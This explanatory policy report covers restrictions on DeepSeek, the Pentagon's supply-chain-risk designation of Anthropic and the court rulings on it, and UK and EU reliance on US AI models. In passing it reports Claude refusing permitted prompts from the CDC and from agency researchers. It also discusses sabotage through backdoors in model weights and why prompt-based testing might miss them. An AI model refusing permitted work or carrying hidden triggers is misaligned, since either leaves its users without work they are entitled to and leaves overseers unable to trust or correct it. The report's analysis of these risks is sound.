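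R1's behaviour somewhat resembles the backdoors that Just Security warns about, which put flaws only into code for particular organisations. But nearly three-quarters of its answers for the Tibetan control system had no severe vulnerability, and in one example for a Tibetan bank the code was invalid, which would alert any programmer. A careful saboteur would probably insert flaws more reliably and less visibly. An attacker who wanted to be able to call the flaws accidental might still settle for a modest increase in them, and CrowdStrike's experiment can't rule that out.

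CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, so it benefits if customers worry about insecure AI code, but it favoured the less alarming explanation. Another team could repeat much of the experiment because CrowdStrike published its list of client descriptions, though not the 50 tasks. Figures for how the same words changed the security of code from other companies' models would be useful, since CrowdStrike says that models from anywhere could have similar biases.

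### What the restrictions cover

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, so these early decisions could not have relied on CAISI's evaluation or the CrowdStrike study.

| Government | Measure | App and website | Hosted API | Downloaded weights | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Order to federal bodies, February 2025 | Barred | Barred | Not mentioned separately; the order covers DeepSeek "products" | Data collection and exposure to a foreign government's orders |
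| Taiwan | Ban for public bodies, early 2025 | Barred | Barred | Not clearly separated | Data leaving Taiwan, and censorship |
| South Korea | Suspension of new app downloads, February to April 2025 | New downloads stopped; the website stayed open | Not the target | Not the target | Breaches of privacy law |
| Czech Republic | Official warning and ban for state bodies, July 2025 | Barred | Barred | Exempt under conditions, including local use without contact with DeepSeek | Data handling and Chinese law |
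| US agencies | Separate orders from January 2025, including by the Navy and NASA | Barred | Generally barred | Varies | Security, privacy and the model's origin |
| US Defense Department | Act of Congress, December 2025 | Barred | Barred | Barred, with exceptions | Who developed the model |

South Korea's restriction was the most clearly based on an examination of the product. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean app stores in April. Several South Korean ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their own computers. Taiwan's National Security Bureau also tested Chinese AI apps and reported excessive data collection and pro-Beijing answers, but this was months after the government's ban.

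Australia and the Czech Republic based their restrictions more on DeepSeek's obligations under Chinese law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. That law is a strong reason not to send a ministry's documents to DeepSeek's servers, because no test can show how the company would respond to a future order. The argument is weaker for downloaded weights, which a later order can't change. The state could still have made DeepSeek alter the weights before publication, but the law isn't evidence that it did.

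The Czech exemption follows this distinction between a hosted service and a local copy. The US defence law instead excludes AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, wherever the model runs. This also protects against hidden behaviour in the weights, but it stops the military from using a model that it could inspect and run in isolation.

In Washington, test results have mostly supported positions that politicians already held. Members of Congress proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in February 2025. After CAISI published its findings that September, a congressman cited them to support the bill, according to Axios's *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

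House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues more broadly from the history of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. American carriers bought their equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave. A government that accepts this argument can justify a ban without a failed test, but it is hard to see what test a Chinese model could pass to have the ban lifted.

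The committee also found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. Restrictions on DeepSeek alone do not cover most suppliers. *Red Lines* (2026), a US think-tank report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems.

### China's rules on foreign models

China regulates generative AI services offered to the public on its mainland, whether the provider is Chinese or foreign. Under its interim measures of 2023, services must "adhere to core socialist values", and providers must explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, as CrowdStrike notes. If a service supplied from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. The measures don't apply to organisations that use generative AI only internally.

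These rules mainly target hosted services. They are based on control of content and disclosure to the state, and don't require evidence of sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve mainland China. The same content rules probably explain much of the censorship that CAISI measured. A Chinese developer can comply at home by filtering answers on its servers or by training the model to avoid certain subjects. If it trains the model this way, the censorship remains in the weights that foreign customers download.

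## Why did the Pentagon say a US supplier could sabotage its own model?

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lift two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Officials argued that a supplier that objected so strongly might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. They later dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that it could put unwanted behaviour into the next one. Two courts have since ruled on the label under different laws, with opposite results.

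### From contract to designation

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then the Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

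In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

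Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The courts later decided the two cases on that difference in wording.

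### What each side claims

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation. He warned that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". In a filing on 17 March, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might "disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during operations if it felt the military was crossing its red lines (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). At a hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle said the software might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

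Anthropic replied that it has no kill switch. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, declared that once the military has deployed a model, the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users type. Claude Gov includes software that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't block or change an answer. The two limits exist only in the contract, and the company has no technical means of enforcing them.

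Ramasamy also said that a deployed model doesn't change on its own. To alter it, Anthropic must train a complete replacement, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test before anyone can use it in operations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's answers and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

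### Interference with a deployed model

The government's case combined several claims that depend on different facts. The most dramatic was that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, which would require some way into the classified system after delivery. Michael made this claim in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later he submitted another that discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

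Most of the evidence against remote access comes from Anthropic's own employees. But the Pentagon and its contractors, who run the system and were well placed to contradict the company, did not do so. Michael had mentioned an audit of the existing technology for malicious intrusions, and the government never claimed that the audit found any.

This answer covers only Claude Gov on national security systems. A civilian agency can't rely on the "no kill switch" declarations if it uses the ordinary commercial version, which has safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

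### Changes in the next version

Anthropic could also put hidden behaviour into a replacement model, if the Pentagon's testers failed to notice it. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version and can refuse one it doesn't trust, but it will fall behind if it keeps refusing updates. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that everyone knew the military would need a new model within three months, and that it would be totally different from the current one (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

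Lin observed that the government had offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a planted flaw. That was a serious gap in its case, but it doesn't show that the tests would work. The tests Lin describes rely on prompts and comparisons of answers, and would probably miss a backdoor like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The government could have cited that research, most of it by Anthropic's own staff, though it would have applied to every other supplier too.

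### Behaviour already in the model

The current model might also contain unwanted behaviour from its original training. Cutting Anthropic off from the classified system wouldn't remove it.

Anthropic is publicly known to train Claude to follow certain values, so the model might refuse an order even if nobody has hidden anything in it. The Pentagon can look for such refusals by testing Claude on the tasks it cares about. Neither side produced direct evidence about the secret restrictions that Swingle described. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had only praised Claude's performance, but that is little evidence against a hidden trigger.

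The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with a model from OpenAI or xAI, it would therefore face the same technical uncertainty but have a supplier it trusted more.

### Refusal to supply the next model

Anthropic could also stop supplying new versions, which it could do openly and without access to the Pentagon's systems. The "no kill switch" declarations don't address this risk. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Anthropic's terms unacceptable. That help would have made the loss of new versions less disruptive but would not have prevented it.

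The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). This is the most persuasive version of the Pentagon's concern, but it describes dependence on a supplier rather than sabotage. Unlike a foreign customer, the US government can also threaten to compel an American company to keep supplying it.

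The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI casts doubt on whether it excluded Anthropic because of the company's technical control over its models. By the two companies' own accounts, OpenAI keeps more control over its models on the classified network than Anthropic does, yet the Pentagon announced the OpenAI deal within days of publicly breaking with Anthropic.

### The first rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations had different routes of appeal. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders Trump and Hegseth had announced. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

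On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They agreed to hear the case quickly because Anthropic was likely to suffer some irreparable harm. In the meantime, the company couldn't enter new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

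At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao were more sympathetic to the government. Katsas suggested that, even setting aside the fear of a real-time kill switch, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that distrusts a product can decline to buy it without calling the company a security threat.

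Lin raised the same problem at a hearing on 30 July, when she asked what made AI different from drones, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, an account published on the forum LessWrong. The government's lawyer answered that AI was "staggeringly opaque", so the Pentagon needed more trust in an AI supplier than in a maker of ordinary military hardware.

### Lin's view of the risk assessment

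Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon had based its assessment on "a core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works, and that the fear of interference with a deployed model was "entirely unfounded". She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a company openly insisting on a contract term.

Lin also criticised how the Pentagon had reached its decision. Michael's assessment was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Michael was the official negotiating the contract, but Pentagon rules required the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but Lin found no evidence that his department had considered any.

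Lin concluded that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in several sensitive areas. This evidence doesn't rule out a fear of dependence, because a government can value a supplier's product and still worry about losing it. It is much harder to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would poison its next model.

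### The appeal in Washington

Lin's ruling did not affect the FASCSA designation, and the Pentagon continued to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one, in an opinion by Katsas. The majority held that FASCSA doesn't require hostile intent. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" in the law to include arranging, operating or controlling a product.

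By then, the government had abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This reasoning could apply to any developer, since they all train their own models.

The majority also relied on two past incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In one, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would violate its terms. In Lin's milder account of what appears to be the same operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it, nobody had identified any attempt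 to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA also requires malicious intent. The majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had acted without it.

| | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
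| Early ruling | Lin blocked it on 26 March | The D.C. Circuit left it in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |
| Position on 20 November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The full court still hadn't decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government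 in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon had meanwhile been replacing Claude. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He said this was because the company's terms prevented the military and its contractors from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, and he no longer cited backdoors or sabotage as a reason.

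## How do governments that rely on US models judge the risk of losing them?

The UK government and the European Commission both take the possible loss of US models seriously, but neither appears to have published an estimate of how likely it is or what it would cost. Without one, they have little basis for deciding how much to spend on alternatives. The UK doesn't seem to have a complete public list of the models its departments use, which an assessment would need first.

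### What the UK government uses

In November 2026 Computer Weekly reported that ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools rely on US models, citing the department's reply to an information request. The department withheld its plans for continuing to work if those models became unavailable. Publishing the plans might help an attacker, but keeping them secret prevents anyone outside government from judging whether they would work.

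That reply covers one department. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) records that in February the minister Ian Murray answered a question about whether the government kept a register of its AI systems. He pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. Those bodies were still adding records in stages. A tool that only summarises documents for officials might not qualify, even if they came to rely on it heavily.

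Cloud spending gives a rough idea of how much the UK public sector depends on US technology in general. The Next Web (2026) cites a Computer Weekly analysis that found 95% of central and local public bodies paid for services from the largest cloud companies in 2023–24. Of the £17.7 billion that went to major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to those cloud companies or their resellers. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee puts the government's cloud spending at only about £1 billion a year, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). The two figures seem to cover different organisations and purchases, but the gap suggests that nobody has a firm total. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said that AWS and Microsoft supply up to 80% of the cloud services the government buys, and that officials "don't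 know the exact level of dependence".

Even a firm total for spending would be a poor guide to how much a government depends on AI models. HM Revenue & Customs, the UK tax authority, has given AWS a ten-year contract worth £473 million to manage tax data, and it would need to store that data whether or not it used AI. Another department might pay a few thousand pounds for a model that its caseworkers use all day.

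The European Commission has a more systematic way of grading the cloud services it buys. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 sets eight objectives, such as limiting a service's exposure to foreign law and its reliance on non-European suppliers. Officials grade a service on each objective from 0 (no European control) to 4 (full European control). They also set a minimum grade for each objective, so a supplier can't make up for exposure to US law by storing all its data in Germany. A US model running in a European data centre might score well for the location of its data and badly for its supply chain. The grades cover who controls a service, but not how likely that party is to use its control against the customer.

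### What a cut-off would cost

After the June 2026 cut-off, the UK government told its business and science department to estimate the damage if the US government blocked access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a Financial Times report, says officials wanted to know the effects on the economy and cybersecurity, and expected the work to take a few weeks. A government source told the Financial Times that businesses start planning how to use a new model as soon as it appears, so losing access for even a few weeks would hurt the economy. The government does not appear to have published its estimate.

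The estimate, as the Financial Times described it, concerns new models. A company that loses a model it already uses may have to stop work until it finds another, rather than just miss out on an improvement. The June cut-off provides little evidence of what such a stoppage would cost, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and Fable 5 had been out for only a few days (Key, 2026, *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*).

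Key asks readers to imagine the disruption that an AWS outage causes to banks and government services, but resulting from a lasting policy instead of a technical fault. Over time, she adds, British companies that build on US models would fall a step behind their American rivals, and US companies might have less reason to hire in London.

The harm to cybersecurity is harder to estimate. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the government plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks. If it lost access to these models, attackers might still be able to use them. Attackers broke into the Department for Work and Pensions on 27 November. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools.

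In their University of Surrey paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski cite test results that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half the steps, at about £65 per attempt. But they add that the real attacks on record exploited unpatched software, default passwords and services exposed to the internet. They argue that a pound spent on fixing these weaknesses in critical infrastructure buys more protection today than a pound spent on training an advanced model. If so, a government that has already fixed them would lose less security in a cut-off than the simulated attacks might suggest.

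A rough calculation shows how cost and likelihood combine. Suppose a tax office would lose £1 million a week without its model, and a cut-off would last 19 days, as it did for Fable 5. One cut-off would cost about £2.7 million. If a fallback costs £100,000 a year to maintain and would prevent the whole loss, it is worth paying for when

yearly chance of a cut-off > yearly cost of the fallback ÷ loss it prevents = £100,000 ÷ £2.7 million ≈ 3.7%.

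An official who puts the chance of a cut-off at 10% a year should pay for the fallback, but not one who puts it at 1%. This calculation probably understates the loss, because many departments would lose their models on the same day and compete for the same replacements. A government that used a cut-off as leverage would also choose the time when it would do the most damage.

### The AI Security Institute's access to new models

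The UK relies on its AI Security Institute to find out what new models can do. Developers give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, often before release. That access became less dependable in 2026.

| Models | What is known about the institute's access |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Locked out after the US order |
| Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September | None at release; Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had access |
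| GPT-6 Astra, released in September | The institute tested it before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September | The White House reportedly asked the companies to withhold them until US authorities had tested them |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | A minister confirmed that the institute was testing it |

The Hindustan Times article *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* (2026) reported the June lockout and warned that if it continued, the world would know far less about the risks of frontier AI.

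The September request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico sources cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. By that account, US officials wanted to test the models before the British testers did. But the companies may put a model on sale before the British testers get access, which would undermine testing before release.

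Accounts of the Mythos 5.1 decision differ. ITPro reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute even though it had given similar US bodies access. Butcher, drawing on British newspapers, reports that a White House order prompted the restriction. UK officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

Butcher also cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that he did not name all of them and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is unclear whether the institute can now test Mythos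 5.1. Narayan was confident testing would continue, but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A government that loses access to a model can no longer test it, which is the best way to measure how much the loss matters. To judge the effect of losing Mythos 5.1, British officials would need to know what it does better than the models they still have, and the surest way to find out is to run them all on the same tasks. They would also want to know how well an attacker could use it against British networks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes such information as critical for regulators and officials. A government without this information also bargains at a disadvantage, because it doesn't know how much access is worth.

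The institute could still read the developer's test results and anything US testers published, but it would then be relying on the developer and the US government to describe a model that one or both of them had withheld. It could test a publicly released model as an ordinary customer, but probably only with the commercial safeguards switched on. These limits don't apply to published open-weight models.

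Burnham wants an international agreement to let independent experts monitor developers, and plans to pursue it when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Amodei endorsed the idea, while President Trump has warned against slowing AI development. Without such an agreement, the institute's access depends on voluntary arrangements that the White House can apparently interrupt with a request.

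### Whether Washington would do it again

Some observers think that Europeans have drawn the wrong lesson from June. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, says the administration issued the order as a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak, when export controls were the only tool available to it. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so with less damage to the most profitable US companies. The White House also wants allies to use American AI instead of Chinese AI, and it knows that restrictions can drive buyers away. In 2025 it relaxed controls on Nvidia chip sales to China, reasoning that the controls would only hand the market to Huawei.

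The public record from June mostly supports Reiners on motive. Officials talked about a security flaw, and they are not known to have demanded anything from allied governments in return for access. His argument that a cut-off would harm the US itself is less reassuring, because officials acting in haste issued the order even though it hurt a leading US company.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, also found the June episode somewhat encouraging, Fakti.bg reports. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners, so it had to withdraw the models from Americans too. A government that wants to cut off foreigners may therefore face complaints at home. But Martin warned that the US could use its control over access as leverage.

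The protection Martin described would weaken if suppliers could check nationality reliably, and it already has gaps. In late June, Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, which showed that Washington could choose customers by name. The reported September request was even narrower. A developer that withholds a model from a British testing institute loses almost no sales and inconveniences no Americans.

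In April 2026, before the Fable 5 cut-off, the Open Rights Group warned that Washington could also use sanctions to stop companies from supplying British institutions if relations worsened over Greenland or Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *UK reliance on US big tech companies is ‘national security risk’*. The group cited the International Criminal Court prosecutor's loss of access to an email account, although Microsoft's part in that case is disputed. Onwurah has called the US Cloud Act a legal "kill switch", but that law mainly concerns access to data. The US government's power to stop a service comes chiefly from sanctions and export controls.

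Many Europeans worry about depending on US models without assuming that Washington means them harm. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that the US could shut off its models at any time, "sometimes for opaque reasons", according to The Decoder. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy argued that digital sovereignty means being able to use critical technology even during geopolitical conflicts, and that a country doesn't have to make everything itself to have it. According to Uppsala University (2026), countries like Sweden can't build frontier models on their own, and a private company grants them Europe's strongest cyber capability under a licence that a foreign government issues and can revoke at its discretion.

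A cut-off breaks a ministry's software whatever the motive, so the ministry needs a fallback even if Reiners is right. Motive matters more to diplomats, because advance notice and a proper review might prevent another hasty order but would do little to restrain a government that wanted to apply pressure.

Nobody has enough evidence to reliably estimate the yearly chance of a cut-off, because the only precedent is one export-control order in one summer and US policy keeps changing. Chatham House observes that the US government is now regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it wouldn't, and calls the volatility concerning.

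### Requests for guaranteed access

Allies arrived at the G7 summit in mid-June unsettled by the cut-off, according to Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). The European Commission was still assessing the cut-off's practical effects. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He saw the order as further evidence that Europe needed to strengthen its own technology. The Commission put forward proposals to do so the same month.

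At the summit, the US and European governments discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to advanced US models. Lutnick withdrew the June order two weeks later, which Reiners overlooks in saying that US controls on frontier models have only tightened since the summit. The reported restrictions on British testers in September would be a tightening, however.

In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies. When Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, signed the declaration in Washington, his main request was guaranteed access to US AI technology. Reiners reports that he didn't get even an informal promise covering advanced chips or models. The EU had, however, obtained informal guarantees that membership wouldn't oblige it to copy US chip export controls, for example on the chipmaking machines of the Dutch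 company ASML. France had held up the EU's membership until it received those guarantees.

Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that governments negotiate access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic did not protect customers in June, whereas a promise from the US government would at least bind the party that gave the order. But an informal promise might not survive a change of president or a new security scare, and when Lutnick lifted the controls, he kept the right to reimpose them. A firmer agreement could require notice and a stated reason, and let public services keep using their current models while the two governments talk.

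The US government would need a reason to sign an agreement on access. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that governments tie access to investment in data centres and back their demands with credible trade threats. A group of AI experts cited by Hindustan Times argues that the UK can strike bilateral AI deals with the US more easily now that it has left the EU. The EU and Canada have looked at combining their bargaining power.

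Reiners thinks the US should offer a guarantee out of self-interest, because European fear of a kill switch undermines its plan for allies to build on American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point about satellite navigation. The possibility that the US would deny others its GPS signal prompted Europe to fund its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Unexplained restrictions on AI could lead other countries, including allies, to duplicate American technology at great expense.

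### Washington's case against digital sovereignty

The US State Department considers it a mistake for each country to build its own cloud and AI model. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs and architect of Pax Silica, imagines forty governments that each fund both. He argues that most of their markets would be too small to support even one national cloud or AI company, and that by the time these countries had copied last year's breakthrough, American companies would have moved on. He thinks countries gain more by building on shared technology, and that their lasting advantage will come from what their own companies and institutions learn by using it.

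Helberg argues that a country can lead in technology without making every part itself, and offers the spread of 5G mobile networks as proof. The US had no national manufacturer of the radio equipment, so American companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that ran over the networks.

His warning about wasted money is persuasive, and several European researchers share it. But his essay doesn't mention the June cut-off, and Reiners criticises him for ignoring why Europe wants sovereignty. The 5G comparison holds only if the allied supplier keeps supplying, and Europeans doubt that it will. The US has also paid heavily to remove Chinese equipment from its networks, so it does not treat all foreign suppliers as interchangeable.

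The State Department had opposed other countries' controls on data before June. *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* (Görgen, 2026) describes a cable of 18 February in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly told diplomats to fight measures that keep data under national control. CyberScoop's *No, it's not 'unnecessarily burdensome' to control your own data* quotes the cable's claim that such measures increase costs and cybersecurity risks, and responds that modern encryption can reconcile control over data with innovation. Encryption can protect stored files, but a hosted model normally has to read a prompt unencrypted to answer it, and encryption can't force a supplier to keep a service running.

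### Building models or bargaining for access

Europeans were divided over dependence before the cut-off. Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) described an evenly balanced debate between experts who wanted to decouple from dominant US companies and others, including most member-state governments, who pointed to the lack of local alternatives. The UK government relied on partnerships. Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2026) shows that Narayan told Parliament in April that science diplomacy supported technology sovereignty by building international partnerships.

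On 7 July, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage, which holds that the UK can have a sovereign capability without owning every layer of the technology. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) quotes the committee's warning that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies". In Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Onwurah says that leverage may not be enough and that partners could cut off access on a whim.

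According to eWeek, the committee wanted the government to decide where the UK must own a capability, where it can collaborate and where access is enough. The same exercise would be useful for AI models. The UK might accept access to a foreign model for drafting press releases but insist on owning one that controls a power station. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that the committee also wanted delivery plans, because it feared that without them the government was "substituting activity for strategy".

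Rieck said that Europe must develop and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Röttger disagrees because he doesn't think Europe can produce competitors to Mythos or Fable 5. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed to a shortage of large data centres and electricity, and said that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind over the past two years.

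The UK has announced £1.1 billion for AI hardware and £500 million for a fund that backs British AI companies. The total, about $2.1 billion, is 0.3% of the $700 billion that Hindustan Times expects the four largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026. Onwurah herself doubts that the UK could build a national competitor to the US cloud companies and suggests working with France and Germany.

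British spending so far goes mostly to parts of the technology other than the models themselves. On 2 December, the Cabinet Office announced the first two winners of a £180 million procurement programme in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Arondite will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and Doubleword will try to cut the cost of computing for government AI. Both projects could make it easier for the government to run whichever models it has, but neither will supply a replacement for Claude or GPT.

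Other advisers recommend keeping access to US models while building some capacity at home. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the UK government, wants Britain to keep using the most advanced systems but also explore a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services, according to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*. The council also wants one person in government to coordinate policy on AI sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries can protect their sovereignty by using AI widely and negotiating their place in the global market. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) warns against relying on national champions because AI advances so fast that a decisive lead can vanish within months.

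oiip's *The Great AI Game* argues that open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months, so for now smaller states can still get good enough AI. A government that can manage with a model a few months behind the best has much less to fear from losing access to the newest one.

Woodward and Rogoyski's five proposals rest on a similar judgement about what a mid-sized country can afford:

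- run frontier AI locally, where a foreign government can't switch it off, instead of trying to build a British frontier model;
- list the loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms, so that someone has to act on it;
- negotiate access guarantees between governments;
- invest in the AI capability the country can realistically afford, especially in training people;
- keep spending on basic cybersecurity.

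The second and fifth proposals need no foreign cooperation, so the government could start on both immediately. Running a closed US model locally is harder, because the UK would need the developer's agreement, and perhaps a US export licence, to hold a copy.

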